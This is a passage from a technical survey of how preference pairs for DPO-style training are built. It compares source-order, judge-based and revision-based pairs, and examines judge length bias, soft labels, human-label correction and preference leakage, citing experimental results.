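The gain is much larger if the two teachers make similar errors. If their sideways parts point in the same direction, still unrelated to the student's errors, most of the error cancels in the subtraction and the student can reach about 87 per cent. Models from one family probably share many mistakes and habits, which is a reason to take both sources from the same family, as Geng and colleagues did in their experiments. However, language models are far more complicated than this setting, and the theorem does not predict the plateau at 0.55.

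### How often the order is wrong

Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, which ranks Qwen 3B's responses above Qwen 1.5B's. GPT-4o agreed with this ranking on 80.5 per cent of the 264,806 pairs. Not all of the roughly 52,000 disagreements are errors in the source order, since GPT-4o also makes mistakes.

Correcting the disputed pairs did not help overall. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, while the one trained on rankings by model size averaged 63.4. The GPT-4o student scored higher on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) but lower on AlpacaEval 2, which penalizes long answers. Its answers there were about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o tends to prefer longer responses. Ranking by model size avoids that bias because no judge reads the responses.

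Random errors largely cancel out. If each wrongly ordered pair exactly undid the effect of one correct pair, data with 19.5 per cent of pairs wrong would still have 61 per cent of the effect of error-free data. With 40 per cent wrong, it would have only 20 per cent.

Error rates depend heavily on which sources the developer compares. *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), the programming version of UltraFeedback, reports that GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest average scores, but other models gave the best response to 73 per cent of the prompts. This figure overstates the problem because such datasets collect responses from only a few models per prompt. When four models are drawn from 17, as in UltraFeedback, any two given models are both absent 57 per cent of the time. Still, even models with low average scores wrote the best response to at least 3.1 per cent of the prompts, and a rule that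 always ranked those models last would have rejected these responses.

### Differences other than quality

Errors that follow a pattern are more serious. If the better source is worse at one thing, almost every pair on that subject labels the worse response as preferred. Geng and colleagues found a likely case in safety. They measured how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. The student scored 90.1 before preference training.

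| Pairs used for DPO | Chosen source's resistance | Rejected source's resistance | Student's resistance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | – | – | 79.1 |

The pairs that gave the best general results also caused the largest loss of resistance to jailbreaking. They are the only pairs in which the chosen source was easier to jailbreak than the rejected one, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student learned this weakness along with the useful differences. This is unlikely to be the only cause, because resistance fell with the other pairs too. Geng and colleagues attribute the general decline to the prompts, which all four datasets share.

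Some differences between chosen and rejected responses are harmless or even helpful. In every small-model dataset, the rejected responses were longer on average than the chosen ones. In the dataset that ranks Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B, rejected responses averaged 1,318 tokens and chosen ones 777, probably because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. A student can lower its loss on such pairs by learning not to repeat itself, which is useful, but a competent student already avoids repetition.

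In the published examples, which rank Qwen 3B's response above Qwen 1.5B's, the larger model's response is better in some ways and worse in others. In one, a pupil brings 30 cupcakes for her class, with 24 pupils (herself included) and two adults present. The larger model correctly answers that 4 are left, while the smaller one leaves out the adults and answers 6. In another, both models correctly answer "Yes" to a question about a story, but the larger one adds an explanation that the prompt didn't ask for. In a third, about when humans first settled the world, the larger model's answer is more detailed and better organized, but it places the Levant in Europe. DPO treats all three pairs alike, so it trains the student towards the correct count, the unrequested explanation and the detailed answer with its mistake.

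## The three constructions compared on the same prompts

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of the three constructions is a 2024 study of a single student model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four sets of preference pairs for it from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For the refinement-based set, which follows their CLAIR recipe, GPT-4-turbo revised the student's answers. Two sets are score-based. GPT-4-turbo created the on-policy set by picking the better of two student answers, while the off-policy set reuses responses and scores already in UltraFeedback. For the source-based set, GPT-4-turbo answered each prompt from scratch, and its answer always ranked above the student's. Filtering left 29,000 to 32,000 pairs in each set.

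They trained the student on each set with five losses, for 18 passes through the data, and tested it after every pass. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers from existing benchmarks. The student began at 41.45 per cent on the June 2024 version, 17 points behind GPT-4-turbo. An August version has different questions. The table gives the highest gain, in points, at any of the 18 checkpoints.

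| Pairs | Best loss | Best gain, June | Best gain, August | DPO gain, June | DPO gain, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo revises the student's answer | APO-zero | 7.65 | 5.95 | 0.55 | 5.05 |
| Judge picks between the student's answers | APO-zero | 4.65 | 5.35 | 4.00 | 5.20 |
| Judge picks between other models' answers | APO-down | 2.70 | 4.80 | 1.10 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer over the student's | SFT | 2.45 | 5.05 | −5.00 | −3.10 |

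Revision did clearly best on the June questions when each dataset was used with its best loss. With plain DPO, however, judging the student's own answers did much better than revision. On the June questions, the source-based set helped only under SFT, which ignores the rejected responses. All four preference losses, which use the ranking, lowered the student's score. On the August questions, two of the four gave small gains of at most 2.25 points.

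### Why the loss changes the ranking

DPO fixes only the difference between the two responses' changes in probability. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced alongside CLAIR, also fixes the direction in which the chosen response should move. It comes in two versions:

$$\text{APO-zero} = -\sigma(\beta g_c) + \sigma(\beta g_r), \qquad \text{APO-down} = \sigma(\beta g_c) - \sigma\big(\beta(g_c - g_r)\big)$$

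As before, $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses since training began. Minimizing APO-zero makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. Minimizing APO-down makes both less probable, with a larger drop for the rejected one.

The first column of the table lists the changes in log-probability for the two earlier cases, which have the same DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$.

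| Change for chosen, rejected | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5, −8 | 0.241 | −0.312 | −0.163 |
| −5, −18 | 0.241 | −0.236 | −0.408 |

Which APO variant works better depends on whether the chosen responses are better than what the student already writes. GPT-4-turbo's revisions usually are, so APO-zero suits them. APO-down left the student worse off on these revisions, even at its best checkpoint. In the off-policy set, models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena wrote about 80 per cent of the chosen responses. Making those responses more probable would make the student more like the weaker models, and APO-down gave the best result there.

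D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked the probabilities on pairs held out of training. DPO behaved like APO-zero for the first steps and like APO-down for the rest. On revision pairs, it therefore ended up lowering the probability of the improvements the student should have learned, which is another case of likelihood displacement.

### How solid the lead of revision is

The 7.65 figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, which the researchers picked using the test results. The average gain over the 18 was 2.93 for revision and 1.60 for on-policy judging, each with its best loss. A developer who has to pick a checkpoint without seeing the test results should expect a gain closer to these averages. On the August questions, revision's lead at the best checkpoint shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.6.

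The gain is also uneven. Just over half of it comes from TriviaQA, where the student's score rose from 34.3 to 49.2 per cent. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the student's score fell from 43.7 to 39.0 per cent.

On AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, the best student trained on its own judged answers gained 7.6 points and the best student trained on revisions gained 5.1. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust MixEval-Hard more because its questions have known answers, while AlpacaEval relies on a judge's preferences. They also doubt the length adjustment. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there are no short answers to use in estimating how it would do at equal length. The student trained by SFT on GPT-4-turbo's own answers gained 7.0 points on AlpacaEval, which looks suspicious because its answers also grew by about 1,900 characters.

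Their appendix contains a more worrying result. They split every pair into two separate examples, one labelled good and one labelled bad, and trained with the same APO-zero terms. APO-zero is already a sum of one term for each response, so the split should change little except how the responses are grouped into training batches. Yet the best June gain from revisions dropped from 7.65 to 1.40, while the gain from on-policy judging fell only from 4.65 to 4.35. Since the gain from revisions depends so heavily on batching, much of it may be luck.

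The comparison between revisions and GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers is much more reliable. These two sets differ in whether GPT-4-turbo started from the student's text. Revision won seven of the eight comparisons, which covered four preference losses on two versions of the test, often by 5 points or more. The probabilities changed similarly during training on both sets, so the student was fitting both kinds of pair, but it apparently learned more irrelevant differences from the fresh answers.

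The experiment supports revision over ranking a stronger model's answers above the student's. It gives weak evidence for preferring revision to judging the student's own answers, and no evidence for that preference if the developer uses plain DPO.

### Measuring useful difference against total difference

If irrelevant differences are the trouble, it should be possible to measure them before training. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a score for this purpose, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

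$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(m) - 0.5}{e + d + 1}$$

Here $m$ is the margin between the two responses according to a reward model, $e$ is the number of token edits that turn one into the other, and $d$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the untrained student. The numerator stands for the difference the student should learn, and the denominator for all the differences it could learn.

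Suppose one pair has a margin of 1, an edit distance of 180 and a log-probability difference of 50. Its DCRM is 0.231/231, or 0.0010. A second pair has a margin of 2, an edit distance of 560 and a log-probability difference of 200, so its DCRM is 0.381/761, or 0.0005. The second pair scores half as high despite having twice the margin, because its edit distance and log-probability difference are much larger.

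Huang and Goyal compared three types of dataset on 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In the single-source type, one model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The mixed type paired one response from Gemma-2-9B-IT with one from Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the reward model ranked the two. The fixed-order type used the same pairs but always ranked Gemma's response higher. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates after DPO.

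| Pairs | Llama-2-7B-Chat (%) | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Student's own responses, judged | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma's responses, judged | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral's responses, judged | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Gemma and Mistral, judged | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma always over Mistral | 13.3 | 17.8 |

(Huang and Goyal's main table prints 10.3 as the last figure for the smaller student, but their full results assign that number to pairs that rank Gemma over Llama 3.)

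The fixed order did worst with both students and with a third, Gemma-2B-IT, for which Llama 3 always ranked above Mistral. Whether it left students worse than they started depends on the measure. Across five fixed-order runs, four students fell below their starting point on AlpacaEval's raw win rate, but only one did after the length adjustment. Llama-2-7B-Chat also scored lower on tests with right answers. When Gemma always ranked above Mistral, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 23.3 to 18.6 per cent, and its MixEval-Hard score fell by 4 points.

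The students had clearly learned a shortcut. Huang and Goyal found that, of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most in Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers, five were emoji tokens and most of the others marked bold text or bullet points. These kinds of token were also much more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's. In a separate test on mathematics, always ranking human solutions above the student's own lowered GSM8K accuracy from 23.9 to 18.2 per cent, and the student wrote more digits, in repetitive and often nonsensical calculations.

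Mixing two sources was not harmful in itself. Huang and Goyal chose each single-source pair from five responses per prompt, but each mixed pair from only two. When they instead took the widest-margin pair from five responses by each model, the mixed sets rose to 16.2 and 21.7 per cent, about level with the sets from Gemma or Mistral alone.

Across the datasets for one student, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. DCRM still accounted for only about a third of the variation in that gain, and its correlation was lower on Arena-Hard (0.49) and MT-Bench (0.20). For Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2B-IT, the student's own responses also had the smallest log-probability differences, so part of the correlation may just reflect the benefit of on-policy text.

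A better test is to use DCRM to pick pairs from a fixed pool. For Llama-3.2-1B, choosing the mixed pairs by DCRM gave 24.5 per cent, nearly 3 points more than choosing them by margin. For Llama-2-7B the advantage was only 0.6 points. Similarity between responses helps only if a real difference in quality remains. When Huang and Goyal dropped the reward margin from the formula and picked the most similar responses, Llama-2-7B's result with its own responses fell from 22.4 to 14.8 per cent.

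None of these datasets contained revisions. The two answers in a revision pair differ by only a few edits, which raises DCRM, but the student usually gives another model's revision a much lower probability than its own answer, which lowers DCRM.

### Pairs for DPO and pairs for reward models

Source order looks far better in a more recent comparison. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses to the UltraFeedback prompts from 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. They then used nine methods to select pairs, each choosing one pair per prompt. On each set of pairs, they trained a reward model and, using DPO, a student. Both started from the Tülu 3 model that had been through SFT only.

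The source-based method always ranked Qwen3 32B's response above Qwen3 0.6B's, without using a judge. For the other methods, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored responses from 1 to 5. MaxMin needs scores for all 30 responses to pick the best and the worst. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two methods the researchers propose, need scores for only two. A small reward model first predicts the quality of every response, with a range of uncertainty, and the method selects two responses likely to be far apart in quality. DTS uses the same predictions to select two responses that are both likely to be excellent.

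| How the pair was selected | Chosen, rejected (mean score) | Student's gain with DPO | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 4.55, 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 4.75, 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71, 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| MaxMin | 4.93, 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Two random responses, judged | 4.52, 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four over a random one | 4.75, 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
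| DTS | 4.86, 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |

The gains are in points, averaged over four benchmarks for the student and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. Source order produced the best student and the worst reward model of the nine methods. It also produced the worst reward model on three other sets of prompts.

Melikidze and colleagues blame a lack of diversity. A reward model can plausibly fit these pairs by learning to recognize which of two Qwen models wrote a text, which is of little use on a benchmark with answers from many other models. A DPO student has an easier task because the pairs only need to improve its own answers, and it never has to rank answers from unfamiliar models.

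Much of the student's gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, where its score rose 31.6 points. On the other three benchmarks, source order gains an average of 7.7 points and DRTS 8.3. Five repeat runs of DRTS averaged a gain of 11.4 points rather than 12.7, so small differences at the top of the table mean little.

The choice of loss mattered here as well. With SimPO, source order gained 14.5 points, less than random judged pairs (16.6). With IPO, another pairwise loss, source order gained 9.8 points and random judged pairs gained 12.3. The source-based method's lead was specific to DPO, just as revision's lead in the 2024 experiment was specific to APO-zero.

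### Quality of the chosen response or size of the gap

Geng and colleagues concluded that the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses drives preference training once the chosen responses are about as good as the student's own. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concluded nearly the opposite, that the quality of the chosen response matters most. The disagreement is sharper because both groups, like Melikidze and colleagues, trained the same SFT-only version of Tülu 3.

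Pan and colleagues used a reward model's scores to build UltraFeedback pairs, controlling the quality of the responses and the gap between them. In two cases they kept the chosen responses the same and changed only the rejected ones. The reward model's scores can be negative, and higher is better.

| Mean score of chosen responses | Mean gap | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
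| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The quality of the chosen responses affected the win rate more than the gap between chosen and rejected responses did. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was similar, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical. The effects on other benchmarks were smaller but mostly in the same direction.

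They also offer a theoretical argument. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws, the student that minimizes the DPO loss has the form

$$p^*(y) \propto q(y)\left(\frac{P_c(y)}{P_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $P_c(y)$ and $P_r(y)$ are the probabilities of response $y$ among the chosen and the rejected responses. Pan and colleagues infer that a student can't be expected to become much better than its chosen examples. The formula doesn't support this. Suppose the student already uses a sound method for 70 per cent of its answers, while 60 per cent of the chosen responses and 40 per cent of the rejected ones use it. Even with $\beta = 1$, the ideal student uses the sound method 84 per cent of the time, well above the chosen responses' 60. With $\beta = 0.1$ the figure is over 99.9 per cent. Real training stops long before this optimum, but the direction agrees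 with Geng and colleagues' result.

On AlpacaEval 2, Geng and colleagues' student model rose from 12.2 to 36.1 per cent after DPO on pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen response and the 1.5B model wrote the rejected one. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scores 17.8 per cent. Pan and colleagues got a similar 36.5 per cent by pairing the highest-scoring of five responses with the lowest-scoring one.

The 2026 comparison also contains evidence against Pan and colleagues' conclusion. DRTS and the best-of-four rule drew on the same 30 models, and their chosen responses had the same average quality, 4.75. But the gap between chosen and rejected responses was about three times as wide with DRTS, and the student's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was about 34 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for best-of-four. DTS paired excellent chosen responses with rejected ones that were nearly as good, and the student hardly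 improved.

Both sides can probably be right about their own data. Pan and colleagues built the pairs in the table from UltraFeedback's original responses, which mostly come from 2023 models. The rejected responses in that pool were very likely already worse than the student's own answers, so making them even worse added little, while the chosen ones had plenty of room to improve. Melikidze and colleagues' pool consists largely of strong recent models. Nearly all its chosen responses were good, and a randomly picked rejected one was often good too, so the rejected side was the one left to improve. The gain from DRTS fell from 11.2 points to 1.7 when they restricted the pool to its 15 largest models, and to 7.3 with the 15 smallest.

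This suggests that the chosen response should be at least about as good as the student's usual answer, and the rejected one clearly worse. That rule would also fit the harm that Geng and colleagues saw from ranking Qwen 2.5 72B over 32B or 14B, where both sides were better than the student. Testing the rule directly would require scoring the student's own answers on the same scale as the pairs and varying each side separately, which these studies did not do.

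Under SimPO, DRTS and the best-of-four rule tied at 18.1 points even though their gaps differed, so the gap may matter partly because of DPO and its settings.

### Why source order helps in some experiments and harms in others

The conflicting results for source order come from quite different setups.

| Chosen source over rejected source | Same family | Student's part | Result with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
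| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Yes | None | Average up 6.2 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | Yes | None | Average up 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B over Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | Wrote the chosen half | Average up 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B over Mistral 7B (Llama 2 student) | No | None | AlpacaEval up 0.7, GSM8K down 4.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo over Llama 3 8B | No | Wrote the rejected half | MixEval-Hard down 5.0 (June) |

**Model family** is the explanation that best fits the table. Two models from one developer tend to share habits of layout and tone, so they differ mainly in competence. Gemma's responses contain far more emojis and bold text on average than Mistral's, and DPO cannot separate that difference from quality. But Jung and colleagues ordered UltraFeedback's models by benchmark scores without keeping to one family, and students trained on that order did as well as those trained on the judged order. Ranking Qwen 2.5 72B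 over 32B also did harm, even though both models belong to the same family. No experiment has varied the family while keeping the competence gap and the student constant, for example by pairing Qwen 2.5 3B with a Llama model as weak as Qwen 1.5B.

Which model wrote the chosen response and which wrote the rejected one clearly matters, though it can't be the whole explanation. Work by He and colleagues came closest to isolating this factor. Their student got worse when its own responses were always the rejected ones and improved when they were always the chosen ones, and a judge agreed with the order each time. But CLAIR also puts the student's response on the rejected side of every pair, and it gave the highest score in the 2024 experiment. The pairs of Gemma and Mistral responses contain nothing by the student and still did badly.

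Pan and colleagues trained a student on fixed, high-quality chosen responses and took each rejected response from the student's current version. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 37.6 per cent, almost the same as the 35.8 per cent from SFT on the chosen responses alone. Their proof uses the fact that the gradient of a model's log-probability, averaged over the model's own samples, is zero. The push away from fresh rejected responses therefore cancels out when $\beta$ is small, leaving the SFT gradient and a pull towards the reference model.

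Training on the GPT-4-turbo pairs helped with SFT but did harm with DPO. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues sampled the student's answers once, before training, and reused them for 18 passes, so the cancellation holds only at the start. After that, training keeps pushing the student away from answers it has already stopped giving. These stale rejected responses may be part of the problem, but nobody has compared fresh and stale ones on the same source-ordered prompts.

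**The size of the gap** between the two source models affects how many pairs are ranked in the wrong order. Gemma's response was always ranked above Mistral's, but a reward model rated it higher in only about 70 per cent of pairs. GPT-4o rated Qwen 3B's response above Qwen 1.5B's in 80.5 per cent. Using the reward model to order the same Gemma and Mistral responses improved AlpacaEval results by 0.9 points for one student model and 2.2 for the other.

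Reversing 30 per cent of the pairs both corrects errors and breaks the perfect link between Gemma's style and the chosen response, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Huang and Goyal could have separated them by deleting the disputed pairs instead, which would have removed the errors and kept the link. In any case, a narrow quality gap can't explain the failure of GPT-4-turbo's answers, which were far better than the student's.

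**The choice of benchmark** considerably changes the size of the effects but does not explain why their sign changes. Melikidze and colleagues' average relies heavily on AlpacaEval 2, and fixed-order students look worse on the raw AlpacaEval win rate than on the adjusted one. But on GSM8K alone, ranking Qwen 3B over 1.5B raised Tülu 3's accuracy from 76.0 to 83.4 per cent, while ranking Gemma over Mistral lowered Llama 2's. This is the easiest of the four factors to check because each group tested the same students on several benchmarks.

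The students also differ in whether they had already received preference training, which none of these experiments controls for. The large gains came from models that had been through SFT but no preference training. The students that did badly were finished chat models, which their developers had already trained on preference data. Such a model has less to learn from a rough quality signal and is more easily harmed by a change of style. Llama 3.1 8B, the only finished model in the table that improved, gained just 0.4 points, from pairs in which it had written the chosen response. Training the SFT-only Tülu 3 on the Gemma-over-Mistral pairs, or Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs, would show how much of the conflict between the results comes from the student.

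## How a teacher's bias enters the pairs and grows in training

The student can learn any regular difference between chosen and rejected responses, including one that comes from a teacher's bad habits. Which habits it learns depends on what the teacher contributes. A judge supplies only labels, so its bias can only affect which of the available texts wins. A reviser writes the chosen response itself, so its tone and habitual phrases enter the pairs along with the correction. In source-based construction, nobody reads the responses before ranking them, so every difference between the two source models enters the pairs.

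### What a judge prefers besides quality

Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that judge models tend to prefer longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction method that starts from these biases.

Order bias is fairly easy to deal with. Suppose a judge rates answer A 0.4 higher than answer B inside the logistic function, but adds 1.0 for whichever answer comes first. With A first, it prefers A with probability $\sigma(1.4)$, or 80 per cent. With B first, it prefers A with probability $\sigma(-0.6)$, or 35 per cent. The average is 58 per cent, so running both orders gives the right label. This takes twice as many judgments, but a single run would favour whichever answer came first. When Zhang and colleagues clean up open datasets,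 they have several models judge each disputed pair in both orders, then take the majority vote and drop ties.

Swapping the order of the two answers doesn't correct a bias toward longer ones, because the longer answer is still longer when it comes second. The student then learns this bias. In Geng and colleagues' relabelling experiment, for example, training on GPT-4o's labels led to longer answers than training on a ranking by model size.

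### How a slight leaning grows

A judge with a weak bias toward length can produce pairs with a strong one, because developers usually keep only the candidates with extreme scores. Suppose a judge's score for each candidate is its quality plus 0.4 times its length, where quality and length are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 0.4^2}$, or 1.077, and a candidate that scores one standard deviation higher is on average $0.4/1.077 = 0.37$ standard deviations longer.

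The best and worst of four draws from a normal distribution are 2.06 standard deviations apart on average. The chosen response is therefore longer than the rejected one by an average of $2.06 \times 0.37 = 0.76$ standard deviations.

| Candidates per prompt | Average quality gap | Average length gap | Chosen response is longer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.42 | 62 |
| 4 | 1.91 | 0.76 | 71 |
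| 16 | 3.28 | 1.31 | 84 |

With an unbiased judge, the quality gap for four candidates would be 2.06. The bias reduces that by only 7 per cent, so a developer who checks whether the chosen responses are better will probably notice nothing wrong. But the longer answer wins in 71 per cent of the pairs used to train the student, or 84 per cent if the developer samples sixteen candidates to get better ones. The arithmetic is the same for any other trait that the judge slightly favours, such as a dialect or a political slant.

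Recording only the winner has a similar effect. Take two answers of equal quality, and a judge that prefers the longer one with probability 55 per cent. If the developer records the judge's most likely verdict, the longer answer wins every such pair, and a leaning has become a rule. A soft label keeps the probability $p$ instead, and the loss becomes

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

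where $m$ is the scaled margin from the DPO loss. This is lowest at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which for 55 per cent is 0.2. With a hard label there is no such stopping point, because a wider margin always lowers the loss further.

Soft labels slow the growth of bias but don't stop it. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.2 means the log-probability of the longer answer has risen by 2 relative to the shorter one, which multiplies the odds in favor of the longer answer by 7.4. A student can also go well beyond anything in its pairs, as Geng and colleagues' student did with bold headers.

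Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, extended soft labels with a method called Preference-Aligned Distillation. The student samples several responses to a prompt. The teacher scores each one by its average log-probability per token, partly corrected by how often the teacher would pick that response in a multiple-choice question. The correction is needed because a model may assign a higher probability to a common phrase than to a rarer one with the same meaning. The scores give a probability for every possible ranking of the responses (24 for four responses), and the student learns to match the whole distribution.

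With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 teacher and a 2-billion-parameter student, this raised the student's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 39.5 to 49.6 per cent. Training on the teacher's single most likely ranking gave 46.1 per cent, and DPO gave 43.8. With Llama 3 models, the advantage over the single ranking was only 0.9 points. Gu and colleagues' main results are benchmark scores and don't include a measure of bias. Soft labels also can't help when the judge is confidently biased, because a label of 99 per cent is almost a hard label. Bai and colleagues saw this overconfidence when their labelling model reasoned before answering.

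Length bias can be corrected more directly. A developer can estimate how much the judge's score rises with length and subtract that amount, which would remove the gap in the example. A cruder method, which needs no estimate, is to drop pairs with very unequal lengths. The LLM-jp-4 team did this, and the Olmo 3 team also filtered by length. But an answer may be longer because it is more complete, and then either method discards some evidence of a real difference in quality.

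Zhang and colleagues pick a model at random for each prompt and have it write all the initial candidates, so that one model's style doesn't become a sign of the better answer. The chosen and rejected responses then usually share a style. This also limits the effect of a judge's bias, because the judge can only reward differences that exist between the candidates.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

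If the judge's bias has an unknown form, a developer can estimate its effect from a small set of pairs that have both a human label and a judge's label. Xia and colleagues build this into DPO. Their corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(\ell_i^{\text{AI}} - \ell_i^{\text{human}}\big)$$

$L_{\text{AI}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss averaged over the large set of AI-labelled pairs. The sum runs over the $n$ pairs with human labels, where $\ell_i^{\text{AI}}$ is the loss on pair $i$ under the judge's label and $\ell_i^{\text{human}}$ is the loss under the human label. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for any difference between the models that generated the two sets' responses, and it equals 1 if the same model generated both.

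For example, suppose the student's average loss under the judge's labels is 0.50 on both sets, but 0.62 under the human labels. Fitting the judge has made the student's loss look 0.12 lower than it is, so the corrected loss is $0.50 - (0.50 - 0.62) = 0.62$. Over all of training, the student gains nothing on average from learning a preference that only the judge has.

Training on a small set of human labels alone gives a noisy estimate of the loss. The correction is less noisy because its terms are zero wherever the judge and the human agree. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, using a judge that disagrees with people 20 per cent of the time has the same effect as making the human set about five times larger.

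One drawback of the formula is that long training could overfit the student to the few pairs where the two labels disagree. On those pairs, the bracket reduces to the student's margin, so the correction stays at full strength however well the student has learned them, whereas ordinary DPO updates shrink as the student learns a pair.

Xia and colleagues tested the method by flipping 40 per cent of a dataset's labels at random, to imitate a judge, and then restoring the original labels on a fifth of the pairs. The last row of the table uses labels from a weak model, Qwen3 1.7B, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in place of the human. The figures are win rates in per cent.

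| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO on all reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, weak model as judge | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

The correction recovered 77 to 92 per cent of the lost performance when the errors were random flips. But random flips are noise rather than bias, since they don't push all the pairs in one direction. With a real weak judge, whose errors probably follow patterns, the correction recovered 60 per cent. Xia and colleagues also did not compare their method with DPO on the human-labelled fifth alone, so it is hard to tell how much the AI labels contributed.

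The method treats human labels as correct, but they are often wrong. The students who checked UltraFeedback often disagreed with one another, and on Kim and colleagues' helpfulness test, people chose the longer response more often than not. Some of those longer responses were surely better, but a preference for length is clearly not unique to models.

Human labels also can't remove a shortcut that is already in the responses. Zhang and colleagues point to MM-RLHF, a dataset for which people ranked answers from a fixed set of models. The stronger models won more often, so their style predicted the winner even though no model judged the answers. Correcting a judge with human labels replaces its biases with those of the annotators, which is an improvement mainly if the annotators resemble the people who will use the model.

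### Preference leakage

When a teacher writes text for the student, its style passes to the student and can distort later evaluations. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model grades a student trained on that model's writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers used SFT to train a pretrained Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had all three teachers judge the three students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

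They measured leakage by comparing two judges' verdicts on their own and each other's students. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, and let $A_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

If two students are equally good overall, a score of 20 per cent means that each student has a 60 per cent win rate with its own judge and 40 per cent with the other.

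GPT-4o and Gemini had an average score of 23.6 per cent. Under the same assumption, that corresponds to win rates of about 62 and 38 per cent, so the choice of judge would decide which student wins. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4 per cent, but GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1 per cent. The score only measures differences between judges, so the low figure doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair. It would also be near zero if both favoured the same irrelevant things.

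Using a different judge from the same developer reduced the problem but did not remove it. The table gives average scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini students, grouped by how the teacher and judge are related.

| Relation between the teacher and the judge | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers (new prompts) | 22.3 |
| Teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers (same prompts) | 19.3 |
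| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8 |

In the second and third rows, a judge's preferences passed almost unchanged through an intermediate model. This is a risk for developers who train on open datasets, because few know all the models and datasets behind their data.

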